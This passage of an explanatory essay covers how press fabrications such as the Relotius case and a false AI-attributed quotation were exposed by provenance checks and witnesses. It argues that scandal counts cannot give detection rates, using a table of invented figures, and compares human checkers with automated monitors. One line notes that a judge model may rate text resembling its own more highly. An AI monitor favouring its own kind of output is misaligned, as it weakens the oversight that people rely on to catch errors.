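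A false reference is easier to expose than a scene that Relotius claimed to have witnessed, because anyone can look for the document it names.

### What exposed the fabrications

Evidence from outside the text settled these cases. Style raised suspicion at most. Some members of a German prize jury had found one of Relotius's stories too smooth, but this proved nothing, because good reporters also write smooth stories. Provenance checks worked, and they did not require an explanation of how the false statement arose. Swisher could reject the quotation attributed to her without knowing what Rosenbaum had typed into ChatGPT.

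People with first-hand knowledge were especially useful because they could answer questions that no document covered. Maloof knew that he had never met Relotius, and residents of Fergus Falls recognized inventions that might have looked plausible to anyone else. A monitor that only searches the web might find the *Times* article about Maloof, but it couldn't question him or ask to see his hands.

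Such people can also be wrong or fail to convince. Fichtner distrusted the militia members partly because of who they were. At the *Sacramento Bee*, reporters reviewed an AI-generated version of their own work on sexual assault allegations and missed a sentence that mixed up different women's accounts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The newspaper's owner disputes this and says the sentence was merely unclear about which witness it referred to. If the magazine's version is right, the reporters knew the facts but missed the error because they didn't compare the new text closely enough with their notes.

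Moreno also never met Relotius and spoke to him by phone only once. In Schuler's *Telling it like it is*, Moreno says this distance is one reason he could expose Relotius, since so many others had found him charming. An automated monitor has some of this advantage, although a judge model may still give higher ratings to text that resembles its own.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

Scandals involve only the fabrications that were published and later exposed, so they don't show how many a news desk stopped or how many it missed. When a desk catches an invented source, it deletes a paragraph or rejects the article, and the public never hears about it. A fabrication that nobody detects doesn't become a scandal either.

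The same number of scandals can therefore come from very different desks, as these invented figures show.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications submitted | 1,000 | 120 |
| Stopped before publication | 980 | 20 |
| Published | 20 | 100 |
| Exposed later | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 98% | 17% |

From outside, both desks have ten scandals. Desk A looks no better than Desk B, although it stops nearly everything.

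The cases are also a biased sample of the fabrications that get past editors and fact-checkers. Swisher is alive, well known and easy to reach, so a false quotation from her is likely to be discovered eventually, while an invented remark by a dead shopkeeper may never be. Provenance checks and witnesses recur in these cases partly because a fabrication that neither could expose would seldom make the news. The cases are good evidence that such checks can work, but they can't show what share of all fabrications the checks would find.

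The known near misses are also a skewed sample. Editors who had rejected Blanchard spoke up because her exposure had made the story newsworthy, while editors who rejected less famous fakes had little reason to do so. The closest to a full count is *Der Spiegel*'s review of every text by Relotius, which found falsehoods in almost all of them. The desk had not exposed him over any of these texts. But the review covers only one writer, and the magazine conducted it only because he had already escaped detection for years.
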